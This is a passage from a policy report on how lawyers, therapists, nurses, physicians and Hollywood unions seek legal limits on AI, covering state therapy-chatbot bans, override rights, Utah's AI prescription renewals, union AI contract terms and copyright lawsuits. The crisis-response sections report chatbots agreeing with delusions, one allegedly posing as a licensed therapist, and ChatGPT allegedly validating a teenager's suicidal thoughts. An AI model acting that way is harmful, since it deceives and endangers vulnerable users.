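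The original bill required a credential, since it made the same answer lawful from a lawyer and unlawful from a chatbot, and it set no condition under which that restriction would lapse. Nippon Life unintentionally illustrates the problem by stating that ChatGPT, though unlicensed, scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, well above the pass mark in every state that uses it. Passing the exam does not prove that a system can advise clients, but no score would have made any difference under either the Illinois statute or the first version of S7263. The amended bill needed no such condition, because a ban on pretending to be a lawyer remains sensible however good the machine becomes.

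S7263's main advantage over the old campaigns is who would enforce it. Bar committees used to choose their own targets, but the amended bill gave that job to an elected attorney general with no legal practice to protect. The Illinois case is weaker on this point because a private company with its own financial interest is asking for an order that would bind millions of people who are not in court.

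Limits on AI legal advice would most hurt tenants, debtors and others who cannot pay a lawyer, because they would lose the only advice they had. Clients who can pay would lose a cheap second opinion. A legislature that wants to protect people without lawyers could require companies to test their chatbots on common problems such as evictions and debt claims, publish the error rates, and compensate users for serious mistakes. Lawyers would be well suited to write the test cases, and a chatbot that answered them accurately would pass.

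## Do limits on AI in health care protect patients or clinicians?

Clinicians have had more success than lawyers in getting states to pass new limits on AI. Nevada and Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and Tennessee banned AI systems from posing as mental health professionals in 2026. California's legislature passed SB 903, which would have required a licensed professional to approve much of what AI does in psychotherapy, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's S7263, which failed, also covered medical advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 bills on chatbots in 37 states.

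A bad answer to a suicidal teenager can do irreversible harm, so acting early is easier to justify in mental health than in law. But many people who confide in a chatbot have no therapist, and a ban may leave them with nobody to talk to.

### From protected titles to bans on therapy

These laws differ mainly in what they forbid. The mildest only bar software from posing as a clinician, while the strictest bar it from doing a clinician's work.

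| Law | What it forbids | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's nursing title law | AI using the title "nurse" | Enacted 2025 |
| California AB 489 | AI using a protected health title, or implying that a licensed person is giving the advice | Enacted 2025 |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | Enacted 2026 |
| Nevada AB 406 | Claiming that AI can provide mental health care, or offering AI programmed to provide it | Enacted 2025 |
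| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy by anyone without a licence, and therapeutic conversation between AI and clients | Enacted 2025 |
| California SB 903 | Marketing companion chatbots as therapy, and using AI for diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions without a professional's approval | Vetoed 2026 |

News reports often group these laws together. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) lists Tennessee among five states with laws similar to Illinois's. But a Tennessee company may still offer a chatbot that discusses depression if it does not present it as a professional.

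The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. These professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it detect a client's emotions or hold a therapeutic conversation, even under their supervision. The Act counts offering reassurance or empathy to a distressed client as therapeutic communication. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, presumably to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on AI, but read literally it also stops psychiatrists from offering therapy.

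The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. People in Illinois can probably still tell ChatGPT about their depression, since OpenAI does not sell it as a therapist. An app built and advertised for therapy is illegal, however well it works. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the maker of one such app, Ash, was telling Illinois users that the law had banned the app while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its reading of the law looks right.

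SB 903 started out much like the Illinois law. The version that the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) considered in April allowed only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), replaced that restriction with a narrower ban on marketing companion chatbots as therapy. It let clinics use AI to diagnose patients, detect their emotions or decide how urgently they needed care, as long as a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. A tool that the FDA had cleared for the purpose could talk to patients without such approval. AI could also give patients a standard questionnaire and add up the score, but could not tell them what the score meant.

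California's Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. He considered its restrictions too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional approve routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited legislators to try again with a narrower bill.

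### Therapists, physicians and nurses want different rules

Therapists' organisations openly supported these laws. In Illinois, Representative Bob Morgan introduced the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025), and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for it. Assemblymember Jovan Jackson sponsored Nevada's bill. In California, associations of psychologists, of marriage and family therapists and of behavioural health providers co-sponsored SB 903 with the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW).

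The psychologists and family therapists argued mainly from safety. In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), they wrote that AI cannot reliably recognise a crisis or notice the subtle cues that clinicians learn to detect. But CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, and its supporters wanted to protect professionals from displacement as well as consumers from bad care. Padilla had told the Senate committee that algorithms "are not fit to take over the jobs of human therapists".

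The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, had backed the state's title law, AB 489, but both it and the hospitals opposed SB 903 unless legislators amended it. Both argued that licensing law already prohibited therapy by AI, and that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that help patients reach the right care. The Medical Board of California (2026), which licenses physicians, stayed neutral.

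Physicians and therapists would both lose income if patients trusted a machine instead. But physicians stand to gain more from AI that works under their direction, because it can take over notes and screening while they keep the decisions. A therapist's main service is conversation, which a therapy chatbot could replace. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also cited a survey in which half of psychiatrists, who are physicians, and more than 70% of counsellors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall. The difference fits their financial interests, but counsellors may also see more people whom chatbots have upset.

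Nurses were more concerned about hospitals than about chatbots. Their union sponsored AB 2575, which would have let health workers overrule software that recommends diagnoses or treatments, without fear of punishment. Developers and hospitals could not have escaped liability merely by pointing out that a human was involved (California Nurses Association, 2026). Workers would also have received written notice about any such system their employer gave them (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

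Here too, union leaders raised jobs as well as safety. In a press release from the California Nurses Association, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, said the bill would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". At a national union convention in June 2026, Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, accused technology billionaires of wanting to deskill and replace nurses, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

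### The right to overrule the software

Good evidence supports the nurses' complaint about hospital software. In "External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients", Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a program that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the threshold they examined, it missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Nurses who had to follow its alerts would have wasted time on patients without sepsis, and would have overlooked patients who had it if they relied on the program to find them.

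Hospitals objected that AB 2575 went too far. A spokesman for the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would shield clinicians from any consequences if their override harmed a patient. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, the bill's author, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care. In *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a California Hospital Association letter to senators, opponents added that clinicians use AI as an aid and do not leave decisions to it.

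Newsom vetoed the bill on the same day as SB 903. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to sending retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner, who has no expertise in clinical standards. He did not comment on the liability clause, which would have stopped a company from selling a tool as reliable and then blaming the nurse who trusted it. That clause is the hardest part of the bill to call protectionist, because it would have reserved no work for nurses.

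He did sign a milder bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement and bars AI from independently performing any function reserved for a licence holder. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the nurses' union sponsored the bill and physicians' groups opposed it. The law does not include the specific protection nurses wanted from being punished for using their judgement.

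A right to overrule AI becomes less valuable as the AI improves. In "Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning" (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who used it must often have ignored good answers or failed to elicit them. A hospital could protect staff who overrule the software in good faith, record each case, and compare patient outcomes, and after a few thousand cases it would know which alerts to trust.

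### What trials of therapy chatbots found

Most trials of therapy chatbots compare them with a leaflet or a waiting list, rather than with therapists, as therapists' associations do. The legislature's analysis of SB 903 cited an early trial, "Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults" (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), in which 70 students received either Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, anxiety had fallen in both groups, but depression had fallen only in the Woebot group.

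In "Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment", Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. They reported that people who used it for four weeks improved much more than people on a waiting list. The difference was about 0.85 standard deviations for depression, which is large for a psychological treatment, and about 0.8 for anxiety.

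The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which tends to make any treatment look better because people on the list know they are not being treated. The researchers also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of a safety concern, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial is therefore good evidence for a purpose-built chatbot monitored by clinicians, but weaker evidence for an unmonitored one.

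A wider review, "Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Based Conversational Agents for Promoting Mental Health and Well-Being" (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), combined 15 randomised trials and found that depression improved by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error. The committee analysis that legislators in Sacramento read was less favourable, and relied on a blog post for its estimate that the effect of chatbots was roughly half that of ordinary therapy.

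This evidence suggests that some chatbots are better than no treatment for adults with mild or moderate symptoms, though it doesn't show that they are as good as therapists. Many of these adults have no treatment. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. Illinois has banned a kind of treatment with some trial evidence in its favour, which leaves adults there who have no other treatment with general chatbots, which have less evidence behind them.

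### How chatbots respond in a crisis

The therapists' warning about crises has stronger support. In "Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers", Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave language models and commercial therapy chatbots messages from imaginary clients with suicidal thoughts, delusions and other serious symptoms. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Even the better models failed in about a fifth of cases, for example by agreeing with a delusion. Some treated a question that hinted at suicide as a request for facts.

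Chatbots did better when the danger was obvious. In "Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment", McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous. They were inconsistent on intermediate-risk questions, where a therapist would ask why the person was asking.

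Both studies tested models that have since been replaced. In "Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations" (October 2025), OpenAI reported that an update had raised the share of acceptable responses from 77% to 91% in a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work. The scores come from the company's own test, but they show that clinicians can make a chatbot safer without approving each reply. The remaining failures still matter because about 1.2 million people a week share suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures that CalMatters cited.

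Two lawsuits help show which laws address this danger. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.ai. His mother alleges that one falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist, which a title law forbids. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. ChatGPT could have done that without calling itself a therapist, so a title law would have made no difference. The Illinois ban probably would not have helped either, because it covers services offered as therapy.

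Two other California laws regulate what chatbots do without requiring a licence. SB 243, which Padilla also wrote, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, adds independent child-safety audits and lets families sue over actual harm, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. Therapists' knowledge of warning signs is as useful for writing an audit as for arguing that only therapists should respond to users in distress.

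### AI on its own, with patients and with clinicians

In general medicine, AI can now match or outperform physicians on many written cases, but patients who use it don't necessarily get the same result. In "Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public" (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they received the full description. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. The people using the models often left out important details or misunderstood the answers.

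The study used models from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking for missing information. It still shows why regulators should test chatbots with real users and not only on exam questions. It also weakens the case for a ban, since people who used chatbots did no worse overall at deciding where to go for help.

AI has also helped clinicians who kept control of decisions. "AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care" (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a system from OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes, and both companies took part in the research. But a law that made such systems too cumbersome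 to use would probably lead to more mistakes, and the California physicians made a similar argument against SB 903.

One finding supports the nurses' fear of deskilling. "Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy" (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors had started to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. If the effect is real, rules that rely on clinicians to catch AI's mistakes may protect patients less the longer clinicians depend on AI.

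### Which laws the evidence supports

Title laws are the easiest limits to justify as protection for patients. Patients gain nothing from believing that a chatbot is a nurse, the ban doesn't reduce their access to care, and it will still make sense when chatbots are excellent. The same is true of Tennessee's law. These laws also do little for clinicians' incomes, because a company can sell the same product under an honest description. But they prevent only harm from deception, which was absent from most of the dangerous conversations that researchers have studied.

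The bans in Illinois and Nevada go beyond the evidence. They require a human credential, contain no standard that a machine could meet, and have no expiry date. The trials support keeping a therapy chatbot away from people in acute crisis, or requiring a clinician to monitor it, but not forbidding it for an adult with moderate depression who cannot find a therapist. Supporters made little effort to weigh the harm to such patients. Representative Nabeela Syed, in a statement from Illinois House Democrats, argued that no savings could justify compromising on trained human care. Her argument is a reasonable response to insurers that want to replace therapists, but it does not address patients who have no therapist.

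SB 903 was better designed. Its exception for FDA-cleared tools let developers show that a chatbot was safe enough to talk to patients, and the therapists' associations kept supporting the bill with that exception in it. They would be unlikely to accept such an exception if they only wanted to keep machines out. The exception might have admitted few products at first. In 2025, Woebot closed its app, which had about 1.5 million users, partly because of difficulties with FDA authorisation. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health that November, the agency had not authorised any such device. Even a cleared chatbot would have needed a professional's approval for diagnoses and treatment decisions.

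One weakness of SB 903 was enforcement, which it would have left to the professional licensing boards. Practising psychologists hold five of the nine seats on the California Board of Psychology, which supported the bill. Under the Supreme Court's ruling on North Carolina's dental board, such a board would need active state supervision to be safe from antitrust claims. Illinois leaves enforcement to a state department, but its head, Mario Treto, also took a side, contrasting "real, qualified professionals" with computer programs that harm patients, according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*.

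TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that SB 903 put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools. Suppose that 1,000 people complete an online assessment and a clinician takes ten minutes to approve each result. The reviews take 167 hours, or about four weeks of work that she could have spent giving therapy. If the software misjudges two people and she notices both mistakes, the reviews may still be worth it, because one of those people could be suicidal. But if she reviewed only the 100 most worrying or ambiguous results, selected by a simple rule, and both mistakes were among them, she would catch both in 17 hours. A legislature could require that kind of review, along with checks on a random sample of the other 900 results to see whether the rule missed anyone.

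### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried letting AI renew prescriptions on its own under limited conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that agrees to supervision. In January 2026, it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. A patient pays $4 and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. The system then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician. It may not prescribe anything new or renew controlled drugs.

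Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue more in that class by itself. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI. According to Politico, the company had shown Utah's regulators a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plans matched physicians' plans 99.2% of the time. This is only indirect evidence, because renewing a blood pressure drug differs from treating a new illness, and the AI and a physician can agree on a plan that is wrong.

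The American Medical Association objected. Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physician input posed serious risks to patients and physicians. The association's members earn money from appointments that exist mainly to renew prescriptions, but his warning still deserves an answer because a small review can miss serious errors. If reviewers find none in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the usual upper limit is three divided by the number of cases). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, physicians would have to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

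Nobody needs to check that many renewals in advance, because some patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. Utah could keep sampling renewals after the first 250, compare patients' hospital admissions with those of patients whose physicians renewed the same drugs, and withdraw permission for any class of medicine where the results were poor. Judged by the five questions, the trial is much closer to a safety rule than the Illinois ban. It requires the AI to perform well, it can expand or end as results come in, and it is run by a state office that doesn't practice medicine. Its weakest point is that it requires so little evidence before the AI can work alone.

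The AMA, like the California physicians who opposed SB 903, wanted AI to remain available but under physicians' direction. In the studies of nurse practitioners, a similar requirement that a physician be involved in prescribing raised prices without any measured gain in safety. Physician involvement may be worth more with AI, at least while the error rate is unknown. Sedasys, the sedation machine, had to have an anaesthesia professional nearby for a similar reason.

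### How a self-interested warning can be right

Therapists learn to recognize warning signs, such as a worrying silence, through years of paid work with patients. Because their expertise and income come from the same work, they usually have a financial interest in the subjects they know best. Discounting everything they say about chatbots would mean discarding most of what anyone knows about how chatbots fail. But therapists learn less from their work about people who never reach a therapist, which may be why their associations have been more accurate about the danger of chatbots in a crisis than about the drawbacks of a ban.

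NUHW's complaint against Kaiser Permanente, a large health company in California, shows how such a warning can be useful. Kaiser has an online questionnaire for patients who think they may have anxiety or depression. The union alleges that the questionnaire recommends care instantly, too fast for a licensed person to have read the answers. Kaiser told CalMatters that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. The union represents therapists, so it would gain if Kaiser had to employ more of them for this work. But patients could hardly have made this complaint, because they do not see what happens between their answers and the recommendation. State regulators are investigating and can ask Kaiser for records showing who reviewed the answers and how many patients directed to less urgent care later needed emergency treatment.

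## What have actors, writers and artists won through strikes, lawsuits and lobbying?

Creative workers have no licensing board that could keep AI out of their trades, so they have relied on unions, copyrights and fame. Since 2023 they have won contracts that govern AI across most of Hollywood, a $1.5 billion settlement from an AI developer, and several state laws on digital replicas. Most of these wins give creators a right to refuse, to be paid or to be notified, but very few stop a company from using AI in place of a person.

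### The 2023 writers' and actors' strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike for almost five months from May 2023. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, joined in July and settled in November. Both unions fought largely over pay from streaming, but AI was one of the hardest subjects to settle. The studios, which bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, at first offered the writers only annual meetings about technology.

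The writers' contract allows studios to generate scripts with AI but removes most of the savings. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI output does not count as literary material, so a writer who reworks it is paid as the first writer. Suppose a first draft costs $150,000 and a rewrite $50,000. A studio that generated the draft could otherwise save $100,000 by paying only for a rewrite, but under the contract it still owes the writer $150,000. The savings return if AI becomes good enough that the studio needs no writer. The main deterrent would then be American copyright law, which does not protect work without a human author, so rivals could copy the script.

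Studios must also tell writers when material they give them comes from AI. They cannot require writers to use AI, but a writer can choose to use it if the studio agrees.

Actors were more worried about copies of themselves. Under their 2023 contract, a studio that wants to scan an actor must normally give 48 hours' notice and get consent, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024). It must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and ask again before using the replica in another project or in a new way. The studio owns the replica, as it owns the footage, but usually has to pay to reuse it. A background actor who comes in only for a scan earns a full day's pay, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*.

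Only a few terms in the SAG-AFTRA contract limited the use of AI itself. The clearest, noted in the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, barred studios from using digital replicas to avoid hiring background actors. The contract was weaker on "synthetic performers", realistic characters that AI creates without copying any recognisable actor. A studio could use one if it first notified the union and bargained with it.

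Requiring consent for a scan does less to protect actors who can't afford to refuse. A star can turn down a scan and keep the part, but someone hired for a day to play a waiter might lose the job. Critics within the union made this argument in 2023, and about 22% of those who voted rejected the contract.

### The video game strike of 2024–25

Video game performers, who work under a separate contract, went on strike in July 2024. The two sides had agreed on most other issues but were still divided over AI, including whether protections against it would cover people who supply a character's movements as well as those who supply its voice. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and members approved a new contract in July.

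The contract requires consent in a separate document or a specifically signed rider, according to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. For most uses, an employer cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer. The employer must also disclose whether the replica will improvise dialogue with players, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use racial slurs or other sensitive language. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* reported that performers can suspend consent for new material during a strike.

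Under the agreement described in Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*, a performer earns a session fee for every 300 lines, of about ten words each, generated with a replica of their voice. A studio that generates 3,000 lines for a game would owe the performer ten session fees. This gives the original performer a share of the savings, but another actor who might have had the part gets nothing.

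A dispute over the game Fortnite had already shown this problem. In May 2025, players could talk to the *Star Wars* villain Darth Vader, who answered in an AI-generated version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had agreed before his death to let a voice-cloning company use his recordings, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. But other actors had made a living by imitating his Vader in games, and his consent did not protect their jobs. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board, complaining that the game's producer had replaced their work without notice or bargaining. In April 2026, Fortnite's owner began letting people who build their own worlds in the game add talking AI characters.

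### The 2026 contracts

Writers and actors both negotiated new contracts in 2026 without striking. The writers approved theirs in April, and the actors approved theirs in June with more than 90% of the vote, on a turnout of about 19% (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

AI was a small part of the writers' deal, as The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* noted. The guild's priority was its health fund, which had suffered from rising medical costs and a shortage of work, and the guild expects $280 million in new contributions from the companies. The one new AI term applies when a studio licenses scripts, or films based on them, to train a commercial AI system. The studio must then notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to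 pay them.

According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to make a much larger demand, that any production using a synthetic performer pay a human actor's wage into a fund. People in Hollywood called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It resembled the royalty on records that musicians won in the 1940s. The studios would not consider it, arguing that they were not yet using synthetic performers.

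They accepted a conditional limit instead, set out in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human and a digital replica of a real actor. A studio must notify the union and bargain, which takes about 26 days according to Labor Tools. If the studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than the wage a human would have earned.

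The contract does not define "significant additional value". A studio might argue that a cheaper cast would let it afford better effects, and nobody knows whether an arbitrator would agree. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this uncertainty itself deters studios, because they have to plan shooting schedules around a dispute they might lose. He told Labor Tools that the union could not have enforced a complete ban, because AI companies outside the contract could still make synthetic performers and undercut the studios.

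Other terms closed gaps in the 2023 contract. Studios can now build replicas from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and these replicas get the same protection as scanned ones. During a strike, studios may not use a replica if they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, studios will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, which the 2023 contract did not require.

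Both contracts last until 2030, a year longer than usual, and the unions have given up the right to strike over these terms in the meantime. By 2030 AI may be able to do much more of their members' work, which would weaken a strike.

### Evidence on compliance

Most of the evidence about compliance comes from the unions, which have a reason to present their contracts as effective but also a reason to expose studios that break them. In 2025 the WGA's magazine, *Written By*, reported that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to rework them. This may be because of the contract, or because studios had little use for AI scripts at the time. It would also be hard to detect an executive privately asking a chatbot for plot ideas.

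Replicas are harder to police because they are files that people can copy. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in 2024 that its film contract had no rules on storing replicas securely and that it was still talking to companies that might track them. The 2026 contract requires studios to restrict access to them and take reasonable precautions against misuse. It also keeps a studio responsible for a replica it sells, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same obligations.

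The video game contract gives the union better evidence of violations. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the performers' pay. Without these reports, the union would have to look for violations by playing the games, and would miss most of them.

A studio can comply fully with these contracts and still use AI to replace people they do not cover. In July 2025, Netflix disclosed that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said this was ten times faster than the usual methods. Few of the visual effects artists who create such scenes have a union contract.

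### Copyright lawsuits and fair use

Many novelists and illustrators have no employer to strike against and have sued AI companies instead. Developers copy vast numbers of books, images and articles to train their models, and copying a protected work without permission normally infringes its copyright. Some plaintiffs also allege that a developer took its copies from pirate websites, or that its model reproduces their work for users.

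The developers' main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A developer's case is stronger if its use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work, as a book review does when it quotes a paragraph. The case is weaker if the result takes customers from the original, as a pirated paperback does.

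In the first major ruling on AI training, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025), a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had no fair use defence for copying summaries of court decisions to train a rival legal search tool. The tool competed directly with the service Ross had copied from, and the judge stressed that it was not generative AI. The WGA, which filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters when Ross appealed, describes the ruling too broadly, as a decision that training on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use.

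In June 2025, two judges in San Francisco disagreed on the question that matters most to displaced writers, whether copyright protects them from competition with AI-generated books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use. The authors had objected that it would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup likened this to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write, and said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because no pupil can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal for this reason, but he ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it had not produced meaningful evidence of harm to the market for their books.

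If higher courts adopt Chhabria's reasoning, copyright could give writers some protection from displacement. Under Alsup's reasoning, it protects them only from copying, so a developer could buy a second-hand novel for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without owing the novelist anything.

### Who gets the $1.5 billion

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but left it facing a trial over the millions of books it had downloaded from pirate websites, because he did not accept that keeping them was fair use. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. The maximum for the roughly 482,000 books in the eventual settlement would have been about $72 billion. Anthropic settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees.

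A judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books on 20 July 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

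The money goes to whoever holds the rights, and for most trade books the author and publisher each get half unless they agree otherwise. If claimants cannot agree on how to divide a payment, a court-appointed official decides. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments, which cover about 70% of each award, as expected in the week of 23 November 2026. A book qualified only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, which excluded many foreign and self-published authors. The deal settles only past conduct and does not license future training.

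### What the courts have not decided

The settlement ended *Bartz* before any appeal, so other judges don't have to follow Alsup's ruling. *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* was still undecided in October 2026, when five entertainment unions filed a brief supporting the newspaper. American courts have not yet settled whether competition from AI-generated works counts as harm to the market, how much of a work a model may reproduce, or whether developers owe compensation for the licence fees they avoided.

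Visual artists are also still waiting for a court to decide their case. The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the makers of several image generators in January 2023. In August 2024 a judge let their main copyright claims go ahead, but the ruling didn't award them any money.

European courts disagree about whether an AI model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not a copy of its training images, because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, because the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word.

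### Laws on replicas and training data

Film actors seldom own the copyright in their performances, and nobody can copyright a face. Actors' unions have therefore asked legislatures for rights over digital replicas, while writers and artists have mostly lobbied for AI companies to disclose their training data and pay to use it.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602 | Voids some contract terms that let a replica replace a performer | In force since January 2025 |
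| California AB 1836 | Requires consent from the estate for replicas of dead performers | In force since January 2025 |
| California SB 683 | Lets courts order the removal of unauthorised replicas during a case | Signed October 2025 |
| California AB 412 | Would make developers tell copyright owners how they used their works | Passed the Assembly in 2025; appears to have lapsed |
| NO FAKES Act (federal) | Would give everyone a right over replicas of their voice and likeness | Reintroduced April 2025; no floor vote that year |
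| British copyright reform | Would have allowed training unless the owner opted out | Government dropped its preference in March 2026 |

SAG-AFTRA helped draft AB 2602, which passed the California Senate by 37 votes to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*. The law voids a contract term allowing a digital replica only if the replica would do work the performer could have done in person, the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the replica's use, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. It extends some of what the strikers won to actors who sign contracts alone, but a vague term can still bind an actor who had a lawyer.

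SAG-AFTRA explained that AB 1836 removed exemptions that had let films and television programmes recreate dead performers without their estates' consent. Payments for that consent go to heirs, but the law also reduces the competition living actors face from these recreations. SB 683 addresses a different problem, that a fake advertisement can do most of its damage before a trial begins. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reported that the union had helped to draft and promote the bill.

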